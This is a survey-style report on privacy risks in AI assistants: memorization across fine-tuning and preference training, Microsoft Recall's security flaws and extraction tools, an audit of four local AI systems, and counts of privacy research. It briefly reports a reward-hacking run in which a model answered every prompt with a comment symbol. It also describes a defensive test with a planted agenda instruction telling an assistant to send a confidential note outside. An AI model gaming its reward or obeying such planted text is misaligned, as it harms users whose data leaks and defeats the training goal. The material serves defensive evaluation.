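
The setting that made such a difference to the file paths is a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning tries to maximize the average value of

r(x, y) − α · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives the answer, and π is the probability that the model now in training gives it. Developers include the penalty because a model that chases rewards too freely may exploit flaws in the reward model. A larger α keeps the new model closer to the old one.

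Suppose a fine-tuned model completes a line with a memorized path 90% of the time and with a harmless alternative 10% of the time. The average log ratio for reversing those odds is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. With α at 0.5, the reversal improves the training objective only if the reward model scores the alternative at least 1.1 points higher than the path. With α at 0.005, a difference of about 0.01 is enough.

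Pappu and colleagues found that all the paths survived with α at 0.5, 46.8% with α at 0.1 and 12.6% with α at 0.005. But a weak penalty let the model memorize more of the prompts used in reinforcement learning, although the rate stayed low. It could also damage the model in other ways. In one run with α at 0.005, the model answered every prompt with the Python comment symbol, apparently because the reward model had learned to score comments highly. Weakening the penalty is therefore a poor way to remove personal data, and keeping the data out of fine-tuning is safer.

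### Training directly on preferences

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the main model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. This is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute, but it makes the words of the preferred answer part of the training objective again. Pappu and colleagues tested one such method on two of Google's open Gemma models.

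| Use of the planted data | Ordinary code memorized | Personal-looking paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference training | 18.2% to 19.5% | 0.6% |

Direct preference training was about as risky as fine-tuning for ordinary code, but much closer to RLHF for the file paths. The main results don't explain this difference, and the comparison mixes two families of models. Still, the result for code suggests that developers should avoid direct preference training for preference data they wouldn't want the model to repeat.

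Later work has cast some doubt on the low figures for reinforcement learning. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that an open reasoning model could reproduce mathematics questions from its reinforcement learning word for word. The model was about a million times more likely to produce some of these questions after that training. They also argue that comparing characters misses most of what a model has retained. In another open model, they found at least ten times as much training data when they compared meanings. Comparing meanings suits their question of whether competitors could copy valuable training data. It is less useful for phone numbers, where a near match is usually harmless, but a paraphrased diagnosis can reveal as much as the original. Their technique works on open models and doesn't apply directly to commercial ones such as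 Gemini or ChatGPT.

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues wrote in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) that research on how memorization passes through reinforcement learning was limited. Most of the evidence for individual stages of training still comes from Pappu and colleagues' experiments on code.

### Recall after training on unrelated facts

Tuning can make a model less likely to output personal data without removing that data from the model. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 models leaked much less training data than the base versions. But further fine-tuning for particular tasks had no consistent effect and sometimes increased the leaks.

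In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested whether training without private data could make memorized private data easier to recall. They took three models that had already memorized some Enron email addresses and trained them on 1,052 short factual questions with answers from Wikipedia. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong one 0.1 and an empty one 0. They describe the questions as free of personal information, although their example asks for a named person's birthday. None of the questions involved an email address.

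The researchers tested the model's recall of 200 email addresses before and after this training. They had excluded any address that followed an obvious pattern, such as a first and last name joined by a dot, because a model could guess it. In one test, they gave the model a person's name, allowed ten attempts, and counted only exact matches. In the other, they gave no names and counted how many real addresses the model listed.

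| Model | Share of the 200 addresses recalled | Real addresses listed without a name | Refusals when given a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005, then 0.050 | 0, then 16 | 86.3%, then 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.050, then 0.135 | 5, then 65 | 12.9%, then 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155, then 0.370 | 50, then 83 | 8.8% both times |

DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three models at 671 billion parameters, went from recalling 31 addresses to recalling 74. Its refusal rate didn't change, so fewer refusals can't explain the increase, though they could explain part of the increase in the other two models.

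The researchers also checked whether the models had simply become more likely to invent addresses. They made up 100 employees with plausible addresses that appear nowhere in the Enron emails, and the models recalled none of those addresses. When DeepSeek-V3.1 listed addresses without a name, 82.0% were real before training and 82.2% afterwards.

A likely explanation is that the training made the models better at retrieving rare facts. An obscure actor's birthday and an Enron employee's email address are both details associated with a name. If training a model to retrieve the first also makes it better at retrieving the second, a developer could increase leaks while trying only to make an assistant more accurate.

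The study has important limits. It tested one type of data from one American company, whose emails have been public for years, so the models may have seen many copies. The training did not penalize the models for drifting from their original behavior, which makes large changes more likely. Zhang and Mireshghallah also reported each model's results from the point in training when its recall was highest, whereas a developer would choose a version for other reasons. They found no sustained decline in general knowledge, but their test had only 60 questions and could easily miss a drop of a few percentage points. Recall rose most in the largest model, but the three models differ in more than size, so size may not be the reason.

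Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Sleeping Secrets*. They found that fine-tuning could revive memorized email addresses in models with up to 4 billion parameters, but not in a matching model that had never seen the addresses.

### Adding privacy to safety tuning

Developers might be able to train a model to prefer answers that protect privacy, just as they train it to prefer harmless ones. Yang, Liu and Li (2026) tried this in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, using direct preference training on two small Gemma models with 270 million and 2 billion parameters. They started with 500 pairs of answers about helpfulness and 500 about harmlessness, then added 269, 538 or 1,076 about privacy. In each privacy pair, the preferred answer withheld an invented identifier and the rejected answer revealed it.

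The researchers measured how likely each model was to produce the hidden part of an identifier, using the average log-probability of each piece of text. Lower values suggest less risk. With the most privacy pairs, the average fell from −7.95 to −10.64 in the smaller model and from −7.35 to −31.91 in the larger one. Accuracy on helpfulness hardly changed.

The effect on safety was mixed. The smaller model's accuracy at choosing the more harmless answer fell from 46.1% to 42.7% as the number of privacy pairs rose. The larger model's accuracy started at 44.4%, dipped slightly, then rose to 48.9% with the most privacy pairs, though results varied widely between runs. All these figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence about an assistant with working safety training.

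The study also tested membership inference, which means working out whether a developer used a particular example in training. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection. The larger model scored 0.804 without privacy pairs and between 0.596 and 0.629 with them. But in the version with the most privacy pairs, the helpfulness and harmlessness examples alone still scored 0.806 and 0.813. Much of the apparent improvement may come from adding privacy examples, which were hard to detect. Real users' ratings would be more like the helpfulness examples, which gained little or no protection in that version.

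The measure of identifiers has a more basic problem. The researchers tested the same 100 identifiers that they had used to create the privacy pairs, and the comparison model had never seen any of them, so it had none to forget. The results show that a model can learn to avoid particular strings when training marks them as rejected, but not that it would protect a real patient's number that it had memorized earlier. To protect memorized numbers with this method, a developer might first need a list of them, which is itself sensitive.

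### Data that the assistant already has

Tuning can also make an assistant leak personal data that was never in its training set, such as messages it reads during a task.

In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models, including several from OpenAI, on 3,000 invented office tasks. In one version of the data, the assistant used whatever emails and files seemed relevant, while in the other it asked permission first. Both versions had equally useful answers, and neither contained an obvious privacy violation.

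The researchers then tested the models on 493 unrelated situations in which an assistant had to judge whether to share something. Models trained to use data freely lost an average of 70% of their original accuracy, and GPT-4o mini lost 98%. Models trained to ask first lost less than 1.5%. Training two of the models on real customer support conversations or empathetic dialogue also reduced accuracy by 17% to 24%. Their scores on a standard test of harmful tasks changed by no more than 2%, so a developer who ran only that test wouldn't have noticed the problem.

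Poor judgment about sharing may be a more immediate risk than memorization for users of on-device assistants. A stranger can extract a memorized email only if the model retains it after training on millions of others. An assistant that misjudges what to share can copy the same email into a message to the user's manager the same day. The models in these tests are now old, and the comparison group showed that developers can train for caution as well as helpfulness.

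An earlier study, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024), also linked RLHF to an average increase of 12% in leaks within a conversation, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the test, the user told the model a secret, asked it to keep the secret private and then asked for it back. An assistant that repeats the secret has ignored an instruction, but it hasn't necessarily revealed the secret to anyone new.

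### What follows for assistant users

The privacy risk of training on chats depends on how the company uses them. Suppose a woman taps thumbs-down on a reply about her miscarriage. Her words are unlikely to appear in the assistant's replies if the company uses her rating to train a reward model. But if an employee writes a better reply that includes her details and the company fine-tunes on it, the assistant learns to produce those details. The privacy terms of the major assistants mostly describe both uses as training or improving the service.

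The same reasoning suggests that training a safety classifier on her chat is fairly unlikely to expose memorized text to another user, because a classifier normally outputs a label or score. The company still has to store the chat, and a human reviewer may read it. If the company also uses flagged chats to teach the assistant better replies, the risks of fine-tuning apply.

A model can memorize a conversation without being able to identify who took part in it. *Hubble* (2025) planted chat histories in the training data of several models. The models memorized the chats but could not meaningfully estimate how likely the description of the person behind them was. This gives some protection to users whose chats contain only indirect clues, but none to users who give their name and address.

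These laboratory experiments used public emails, planted secrets, synthetic data and one hospital's records. None documented a case in which tuning exposed an assistant user's data to someone else. *TRAP* (2026) notes that researchers have extracted contact details from a commercial chat model using only prompts. This leaked training data from a real product, but it isn't evidence that the details came from users' chats. A leak of users' chats would be hard to recognize from outside, since only the company knows which chats it trained on. A user who saw a stranger's phone number in a reply would struggle to tell whether the model had memorized it from a chat, learned it from a website or made it up.

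### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence against memorization is to remove duplicates from the training data. Xiong and colleagues cite research in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data without duplicates. Removing duplicates gives less protection to a secret that appears only once. Repetition also predicts risk imperfectly. In the hospital records that Szep and colleagues studied, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often a model reproduced it.

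Developers can also remove personal details before training, but filters miss details that contain typing errors or are in unusual formats. Given Schwarzschild and colleagues' results, the filter should also treat the prompt and the answer together.

Training an assistant with a reward model exposes it to users' words less directly than direct preference training does. This requires an extra model and a more complicated training process, and it helps only if the developer doesn't also fine-tune the assistant on the same conversations.

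Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. Carlini and colleagues found that common techniques for preventing overtraining didn't stop their small model from memorizing a planted number. Differential privacy did, cutting exposure, their measure of memorization, from 31 to 1.1 at an ε of 0.65. But it raised the model's prediction error (test loss) from 1.17 to 1.69 and made training 10 to 100 times slower. With far less noise, the loss was only 1.26 and exposure was still just 2.8, but ε was a billion, so the formal guarantee was worthless. A developer can therefore get good practical protection this way with a modest loss of accuracy, but can't promise users much about the worst case.

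Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with other methods on modern models. In the hospital task, differential privacy reduced one measure of leaked names by more than 60%, the best result of the four methods they tried, but training was unstable and results varied considerably between runs. Preference training against revealing names and an "unlearning" method that makes chosen text less likely were quicker and more consistent, but both require examples of the data to protect. Combining differential privacy with preference training didn't produce the advantages of both.

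Unlearning may also fail to last. Li, Chen and colleagues cite work in which later fine-tuning brought back information that had supposedly been removed from a model. In their own tests, one unlearning method made the information much harder to recover, so whether unlearning lasts probably depends on the method.

Developers therefore need to repeat privacy tests after every round of tuning, including rounds that use no personal data. They can test for memorization by planting canaries and checking whether the model reveals the secret when the prompt leaves it out. If an assistant reads messages and files, they also need to test what it shares and with whom. A check of refusals and general knowledge would have found little wrong with Zhang and Mireshghallah's models, even though one of them could now recall more than twice as many private addresses as before.

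## Microsoft Recall and an audit of four local AI systems

Personal data can reach the wrong person without leaving the user's computer or being used to train a model. Recall, a feature of some Windows 11 computers, regularly saves screenshots so the user can later search for things they have seen. Microsoft does not receive the screenshots. But in 2024 researchers showed that malware, or someone with another account on the same computer, could easily copy the text Recall had extracted from them. Microsoft rebuilt the feature, but in 2026 one of those researchers found a new way to extract the data it stores.

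### What Recall saves

Recall works only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models locally. According to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, Recall periodically takes a picture of the screen, called a snapshot, if the screen has changed since the last one. It doesn't record sound or continuous video. Software on the computer reads the text in each snapshot and converts text and images into vectors, which are lists of numbers that allow searches by meaning. Recall also stores the time, the window's title and how long the user spent in the app.

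By default, Recall can use 25 gigabytes on a computer with 256 gigabytes of storage, and 150 gigabytes on one with a terabyte or more. Once it reaches the limit, it deletes the oldest snapshots. Microsoft's documents conflict on whether there is also a default time limit. *Manage Recall* says that if an organization sets no time limit, snapshots stay until the space runs out. *Set maximum duration for storing snapshots used by Recall*, a copy of Microsoft's policy text, gives a default of 90 days.

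Snapshots often include other people's information, such as a friend's message or a colleague's medical certificate. Windows requests the account user's permission to save snapshots, but has no way to request the friend's or colleague's.

### The 2024 preview

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024. Within weeks, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont had it running on a computer without the required chip. In *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, he reported that Recall saved the text from its screenshots in a database in the user's folder, where any program the user ran could read it. Windows encrypted the disk but decrypted files once the user signed in, so the encryption helped mainly if someone stole the laptop. Beaumont could also open the database from a different account on the same computer.

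The database stored several days of work in about 90 kilobytes, so a thief could copy months of text in seconds. Beaumont tested this on his own computer with an infostealer, a common type of malware that collects passwords and other valuable files. Microsoft's security software detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then it had taken the Recall data.

Recall's database also kept copies of emails and chat messages that users had deleted, and of messages set to disappear automatically. The sender of a disappearing message had no control over the copy on the recipient's computer.

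In *Windows Recall Demands An Extraordinary Level Of Trust That Microsoft Hasnt Earned*, an article copied on Packet Storm, Ars Technica reported that it had also verified how easy it was to find and read Recall's data. Alexander Hagenah, an executive at the Swiss financial infrastructure company SIX, released a tool called TotalRecall that extracted the data automatically. On 13 June 2024 Microsoft postponed the general release and limited Recall to its Windows Insider testing programme.

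### The redesign and its release

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new version. Recall is now off unless the user turns it on, whereas Beaumont had found it on by default. Recall encrypts the vectors and encrypts each snapshot with its own key. The keys work only inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that other programs and even administrators can't read. To open Recall, the user must confirm their identity with Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, using a face or fingerprint. Once the user has set Recall up, a PIN works as a fallback. Access times out, and the system limits repeated attempts.

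These changes fixed the worst faults of the preview. Someone who copies the files gets only encrypted data, and a person signed in to another account can't use the keys.

Microsoft also added a filter meant to keep passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers out of Recall. In December 2024, gHacks' *The revised Recall on Windows 11 is still recording information* reported that the filter worked at two online shops but missed card numbers typed into a custom web form. Chipp.in described a later test in which the filter caught most of what it should, though the tester got around it with "a little bit of trickery". Even if the filter worked perfectly, Recall would still save a message about a divorce, because the message contains no number or password to detect.

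Users can exclude particular apps and websites from snapshots, and Recall doesn't save private browsing in supported browsers. But according to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, parts of an excluded site may still appear in snapshots, for example in the browser's history or when another page embeds them.

Windows Insiders were testing the new version of Recall by December 2024, and other owners of Copilot+ PCs began receiving it in April 2025. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) reports that the University of Pennsylvania strongly urged its administrators to disable Recall, citing "substantial and unacceptable" problems. Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows* reports that Beaumont tested Recall again and found better security but no way for an app to opt out of being recorded.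 Schneier's *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (May 2025) notes that Signal nevertheless found a way to block Recall from capturing chats in its messaging app.

### The 2026 extraction tool

Hagenah tested the redesigned version and wrote a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026), he reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and the company closed the case on 3 April. His tool takes the snapshots after Recall has decrypted them, so it doesn't have to break the encryption, and it doesn't need administrator rights.

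The enclave can keep Recall's snapshots encrypted when nobody is viewing them, but when the user runs a search, it has to release readable results to the program that displays them. That program runs outside the enclave, according to Microsoft's description of the design, so malware running under the same user's account can copy the results from the program's memory. According to PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*, Hagenah called part of the design "rock solid", so his criticism was more about how data leaves the enclave than about the enclave itself.

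Microsoft says this isn't a vulnerability (iTnews, *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*), and its technical case is reasonable. Windows generally lets a program do whatever its user can do, and PC Gamer points out that a full fix would probably require changing the operating system's foundations. Malware that can read Recall's results could also take its own screenshots.

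But malware can capture only what appears on the screen after it arrives, while Recall can give it months of earlier activity, including pages the user has since closed and messages they have deleted. Microsoft said in 2024 that Recall's time limits would restrict malware trying to "ride along" when a user signed in, but Hagenah's tool suggests that this restriction is weaker than many readers would have assumed.

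GeekWire reports that criminals have already written code to copy Recall's screenshots, but it names no attack or victim. Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall in April 2026, which limits the number of possible victims for now. Some experts quoted in Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) argue that the real problem is recording the screen at all, which no security design would fix.

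*Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes a Microsoft app in testing that saves only what the user selects, so it would collect much less than Recall does. However, WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) calls it a cloud program, so the selected items may leave the computer. As of October, the app had no launch date.

### People with access to the computer

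Encryption protects a user well against a stranger who steals the laptop, but much less against someone who can sign in as the user. Partners often know each other's PINs, and an abusive partner may demand one. Beaumont wrote that privacy specialists he had spoken to were extremely worried about domestic abuse. If Recall is on when a woman reads about a women's refuge in an ordinary browser window, a partner with her PIN could search for "refuge" weeks later and see the page, even if she had cleared her browser history. Separate accounts help because each has its own snapshots and Recall setting. If a couple shares one account, either person can turn Recall on for both.

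On computers that an organization manages, Recall is absent unless an administrator allows it, and even then the employee has to opt in. Microsoft says administrators can't start the recording or view the snapshots, but they can decide which apps to exclude and how long to keep snapshots. An employer could still pressure an employee to open Recall, and the encryption would not prevent that.

Lawyers may also seek Recall data. In May 2024, Schneier (2024) quoted a warning to companies that opposing lawyers in a lawsuit would ask for the data and demand that the company keep the feature on. OpenAI similarly had to preserve deleted chats during its dispute with The New York Times. Recall's records could cover everything an employee had looked at, in any app.

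The risk from repairers depends on what the customer hands over. A technician who receives a locked computer would have to get past the encryption, while one who also receives the PIN to test a new screen may be able to open Recall. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, put repairers in the same class as administrators and forensic examiners, and argue that any test must specify whether the device was locked and which credentials the person had. They treat ordinary apps, malware and people who share a device as separate classes, because a system that resists one may fail against another.

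### Six ways a local assistant can fail

Chung and Badhe, who both work for Google, argue that running a model locally settles only where the computing happens. It doesn't settle which data the assistant combines, what it keeps or what it does with the result. They describe six kinds of privacy failure:

- **Access expansion:** an app or assistant indirectly reaches data that its task doesn't justify. An app with no permission to read email might get the same information by asking an assistant that has it.
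- **Context assembly and collapse:** information from one part of someone's life affects another, as when a note from a therapist changes the wording of a work email.
- **Inference amplification:** the system produces a sensitive fact that none of its sources stated, such as a pregnancy.
- **Persistence and secondary use:** original or derived data remains available after the task that needed it.
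- **Actionable disclosure:** the assistant does something, such as sending a message, under the influence of information that should have stayed out of the task.
- **Governance drift:** an update changes what the system reads, keeps or sends after someone has reviewed it.

Beaumont's deleted messages are a clear case of persistence. Recall's change from on by default to opt-in shows that updates can improve a product as well as make it worse. Either way, reviews written before the update are out of date.

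### The scores

Chung and Badhe compare systems by scoring each from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. A score of 0 requires evidence that a protection is missing. A score of 1 means the documents describe a general policy or a broad control, and a 2 requires a design specific to the feature. A 3 requires enforcement, backed by tests that include attempts to break the rule and repeat checks after updates. If the documents leave an important question open, the score is "undetermined" rather than 0.

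The audit covered Microsoft Recall, Apple Foundation Models, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), and AICore. Apple Foundation Models here means the 2025 version of a tool that lets apps use Apple's on-device text model. PCC is Apple's private server system, and AICore is the Android service that runs Gemini Nano.

| Dimension | Apple Foundation Models | Private Cloud Compute | Android AICore | Microsoft Recall |
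|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data access: using only what a task needs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inference restraint: keeping contexts apart and limiting sensitive conclusions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory and retention | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Notice and control of tools and fallback | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Accountability, user control and review of changes | Undetermined | 1 | Undetermined | 1 |

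Level 2 on data access would require a system to limit its sources for each task and show the user which ones it was using. None of the documents describes a system that does both. AICore keeps one app's request separate from another's, but the app decides what to put in the request. PCC receives the prompt after the phone has assembled it, so its protections are not evidence that the phone chose only relevant emails. Recall lets users exclude a banking site, but a search for a sofa still searches everything else in its index.

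The scores for inference restraint are low for a related reason. The documents describe how access is limited, through separate accounts, isolated requests or encryption. Level 2 also requires limits on what happens after an authorized user gains access, such as labels that separate medical material from work and checks on sensitive outputs. For example, once Windows Hello confirms that a man owns his snapshots, it does nothing to stop a search about a work trip from bringing up a page about his HIV medication while a colleague is looking at the screen.

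These scores are identical partly because the audit covers components, which may have no control over what an app or assistant gives them. A complete assistant could do better. Siri AI, for instance, often shows which sources it is searching, but the audit did not include it.

Whether users are notified of tool use and fallback is undetermined because the documents don't specify who learns what, and when, each time data takes another route. It is unclear whether users are told when Apple Foundation Models call a function in an app, or when a request is going to a server for PCC. Apple's exportable report can show afterwards that a request went to a server, but this doesn't prove that the user knew beforehand.

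Recall saves and analyzes snapshots without the internet, but it occasionally contacts websites that appear in them to fetch icons and other details. Microsoft mentions this on its support page, though Chung and Badhe wanted a fuller specification of the notice, covering what triggers it, who sees it, what data is sent and where it goes. A system with an undetermined score may still notify users. 9to5Mac, for example, found warnings about Google Cloud in some of Apple's apps, but the audit excluded press reports.

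### How much the scores mean

The scores measure what documents support, and Chung and Badhe warn against reading them as a ranking of privacy. For example, PCC and Recall both get a 2 for retention, although PCC's design deletes a request after answering it and Recall can keep screenshots for months. PCC gets its score because the documents specify how it avoids keeping data, and Recall gets the same score because they list what it keeps and how users can limit it. The difference in retention matters to someone whose partner knows their PIN and could look through the saved screenshots.

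Chung and Badhe tested no devices and ran none of the experiments they propose. They relied on the companies' documents, so Recall's scores don't account for Hagenah's tool. A company could also have good protections that it hasn't described, or raise its score by publishing a better specification without changing the product. The documents for Recall and Apple Foundation Models date from no later than 24 July 2026, while those for the other two run into September.

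The authors work for Google, which makes AICore, so they were scoring their employer's product alongside two competitors'. The results show no obvious favouritism. AICore scores no higher than PCC or Recall on any dimension, and when one author gave it a 1 for accountability and a colleague chose "undetermined", the paper used the less favourable answer. However, both reviewers work for Google, and one of them designed the scoring system. They agreed on 19 of 20 scores, but 12 of the 20 were in dimensions where all four systems scored the same. The audit left out Google's Private AI Compute, so it does not compare Google's private servers with Apple's.

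### Testing a meeting assistant

Chung and Badhe use an imaginary assistant to explain what a test of a real product would involve. The assistant prepares a user for a meeting and offers to draft a follow-up email. The tester sets up a clean account with invented data and writes down in advance what the assistant may use: one calendar event, a folder for the meeting and selected work messages. Personal email, chats, screenshots and unrelated files are off limits.

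The tester then plants markers, like the canaries researchers use to measure memorization. The permitted material contains the phrase "cedar-04", and a personal email contains "orchid-17" and mentions that someone is on medical leave. If "orchid-17" turns up in the draft, the assistant has used forbidden data.

An assistant can also reveal private information indirectly, which is harder to detect. For example, it might not mention the medical leave but omit that person from next week's task list. The tester can check for this by running the same request without the personal email and comparing the results. Records of which files the assistant opened would give stronger evidence, but usually only the company can provide them.

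In the paper's example, the assistant has 48 opportunities to use forbidden items across twelve runs and uses none. Chung and Badhe would still call the result inconclusive unless the tester had planned in advance which situations to cover and repeated the test after updates. Their caution is reasonable because an assistant that leaked something in 22% of meetings would still complete twelve independent runs without a leak about one time in twenty. The tester also has to check that the assistant is useful, because one that refused to open anything would pass.

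The next test covers the assistant's actions. Someone has added an instruction to the meeting agenda for the assistant to send a confidential note to an outside supplier. The assistant should treat the instruction as text to read, not as authority to add a recipient. The tester compares the email the assistant proposes with the user's request and checks what notice the user received. The assistant fails if it sends the note. A refusal is evidence only about that attempt, since a differently worded instruction might still succeed.

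### Whether deletion reaches the copies

A single meeting note can leave many traces. The assistant may store an excerpt, a vector, a summary and a conclusion about a member of staff, and further copies may sit in logs or in a tool's temporary storage. In the proposed test, the user deletes the note, the tester waits for a fixed period and then checks every place where a copy could remain. The score is

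deletion score = (copies confirmed absent) / (copies checked)

Suppose the tester deletes five notes and checks six places for each. If every copy disappears except the five summaries, the score is 25/30, or 83%, even though the substance of all five notes can still be read. Chung and Badhe count any unexplained copy as a failure, whatever the overall score. They allow exceptions, such as backups and legal holds, if the tester records them.

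Vectors also need checking because, according to research cited by Chung and Badhe, they can disclose sensitive content from the original text. If an assistant erased a note but kept its vector, someone with access to the index might be able to recover part of the note.

Microsoft lets Recall users delete snapshots by time, app or website. Chung and Badhe say an auditor should still request evidence of whether deleting a snapshot also removes the text, vectors and index entries made from it, along with any backups. Deleting one copy can leave another, as when Amazon erased children's Alexa recordings but kept the transcripts.

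A user who deletes an email in a mail app probably has to find and delete Recall's snapshots of it separately, since Microsoft's instructions explain how to delete snapshots from within Recall. Few people will remember to do that. When a user sends part of a snapshot to another app, Windows creates a temporary file and deletes it after the transfer, according to a Microsoft support page, but the receiving app keeps its copy under its own rules. In the European Economic Area, users can also export all their snapshots to other apps or websites.

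Chung and Badhe want testers to repeat all these checks after each change to the model, the search system or the privacy settings. For organizations with many computers, they propose comparing records from before and after an update to find missing notices and new recipients of data. The records would leave out messages and screenshots, and a computer that sent no record would count as missing rather than safe. Detailed logs also create a privacy risk, since a list of every file an assistant opened could reveal that an employee had been reading about divorce law. Chung and Badhe therefore call for limits on what the logs contain, who can read them and how long they are kept.

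## What published research covers and what it leaves out

Chung and Badhe designed tests for local assistants but ran none of them. Many other questions about these products also have no published answer. Two teams looked for gaps in this research by counting papers. One sorted ten years of privacy research by the kind of leak each paper addressed, and the other examined how much leading companies and universities write about the risks of AI in everyday use.

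### Ten years of privacy papers

Mireshghallah and Li collected papers from eight conferences between 2016 and 2025: three on security (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and ACM CCS), three on machine learning (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS), and two on language processing (ACL and EMNLP). They started in 2016 because that year researchers published an influential method for training neural networks with differential privacy.

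They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 pick out papers on the privacy of modern AI systems. They told it to exclude papers on older statistical methods and papers that only used AI to solve other security problems. The model found 1,322 papers and matched each to one of five kinds of incident. The numbers of papers in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of incident | Examples of research that counts | Share | Papers |
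|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats its training data | Extraction attacks, differentially private training, unlearning | 48.4% | 640 |
| Chats leak from the provider, or users consent without understanding | Encrypted computation, federated learning, secure hardware, on-device models | 43.6% | 576 |
| A model infers a personal fact nobody stated | Locating photos, profiling writers | 5.8% | 77 |
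| An assistant leaks chats or documents it is working with | Contextual integrity, hidden instructions in documents | 2.0% | 26 |
| A model gathers scattered public facts about a person | Extracting personal details from public data | 0.2% | 3 |

Training-data leaks and provider leaks are the subject of 92% of the papers. Gboard's federated learning and Apple's private servers use techniques from the provider-leak category. About 26 papers in ten years fall into the category that covers questions such as whether an assistant should mention a clinic appointment in an email to the user's manager.

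The imbalance was greatest at the machine-learning conferences, where only 4.4% of papers dealt with inference, leaks by assistants or the gathering of public facts, compared with 13.4% at the security conferences and 20% at the language conferences.

The number of privacy papers rose steeply over the decade. In the recorded talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah describes the growth as exponential and says it sped up after ChatGPT appeared. Before 2024, research on inference mostly tried to stop attackers from extracting personal attributes from embeddings. Since then, more of it has dealt with language models that infer such attributes from ordinary writing, a method that people can use with little technical skill.

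Mireshghallah and Li give the shares of the five categories only for the decade as a whole. Few people used language-model agents before 2023, so a ten-year average probably understates how much attention researchers pay to them now.

Errors in the automated labels could also distort the smaller categories. GPT-4.1 chose the right category for 48 of the 50 papers checked. A sample that small is consistent with a true accuracy of about 87% to 99%, and would typically include only one paper on leaks by assistants. An error rate of 4% would mean about 53 wrong labels, twice the number of papers in that category. But even if all 53 mislabeled papers belonged in the three small categories, those categories' combined share would rise only from 8% to 12%.

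The choice of conferences is a bigger problem. The count leaves out the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium and the conferences on human-computer interaction that publish many studies of what users understand and want. Mireshghallah and Li acknowledge that research on people's own privacy problems tends to appear at such conferences. The count covers technical research at leading conferences, so it may make privacy research as a whole look narrower than it is.

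The number of papers is also a poor guide to how much researchers know, because a few good experiments can settle a narrow question and hundreds of papers can leave a practical one open. Much of the work on provider leaks, for example, tries to avoid collecting chats in one place, and it does little to help people whose assistant already sends chats to a company under terms they don't understand. Mireshghallah and Li also call memorization during fine-tuning "understudied", although memorization is their largest category.

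### Research from companies and universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They kept the roughly half that matched keywords such as "safety", "bias" and "privacy", then used an OpenAI model to filter out about two-thirds of those, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A peer-reviewed version (2026) has the same totals.

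The researchers divided credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%) covered what the researchers considered high-risk areas of use. The researchers identified gaps in research on medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, false answers and copyright. Companies had 9 papers on medical settings and universities had 53. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which include the safety classifiers that can send a private chat to a human reviewer.

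The 4% figure comes from searching the titles and abstracts of company papers for particular words, so a laboratory test with invented hospital questions could count, while a study of real users' chats might not. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same team, presents the figure as the share of company papers that examine what happens once people use a system, which the method doesn't support. In a separate analysis, two AI models judged that 15% to 35% of papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with systems in use, though they left many papers unclassified.

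The study provides even less information about privacy. "Privacy and Security" is one of its eight categories of safety research, but that category also covers hacking, surveillance and model theft. Google DeepMind published a noticeable amount of the research in this category, which Strauss and colleagues attribute to its commercial interest in secure cloud services. Their table of high-risk areas has no row for privacy, so it doesn't show how many papers examined what happens to users' data in a working product.

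Strauss and colleagues' count also calls for caution because they report no check of the AI's labels against human judgment, and they name different OpenAI models in different parts of the working paper. They left out Apple and Amazon, so their count excludes Apple's published descriptions of its private servers and synthetic messages. Mireshghallah and Li wouldn't have collected those descriptions either, because they weren't conference papers.

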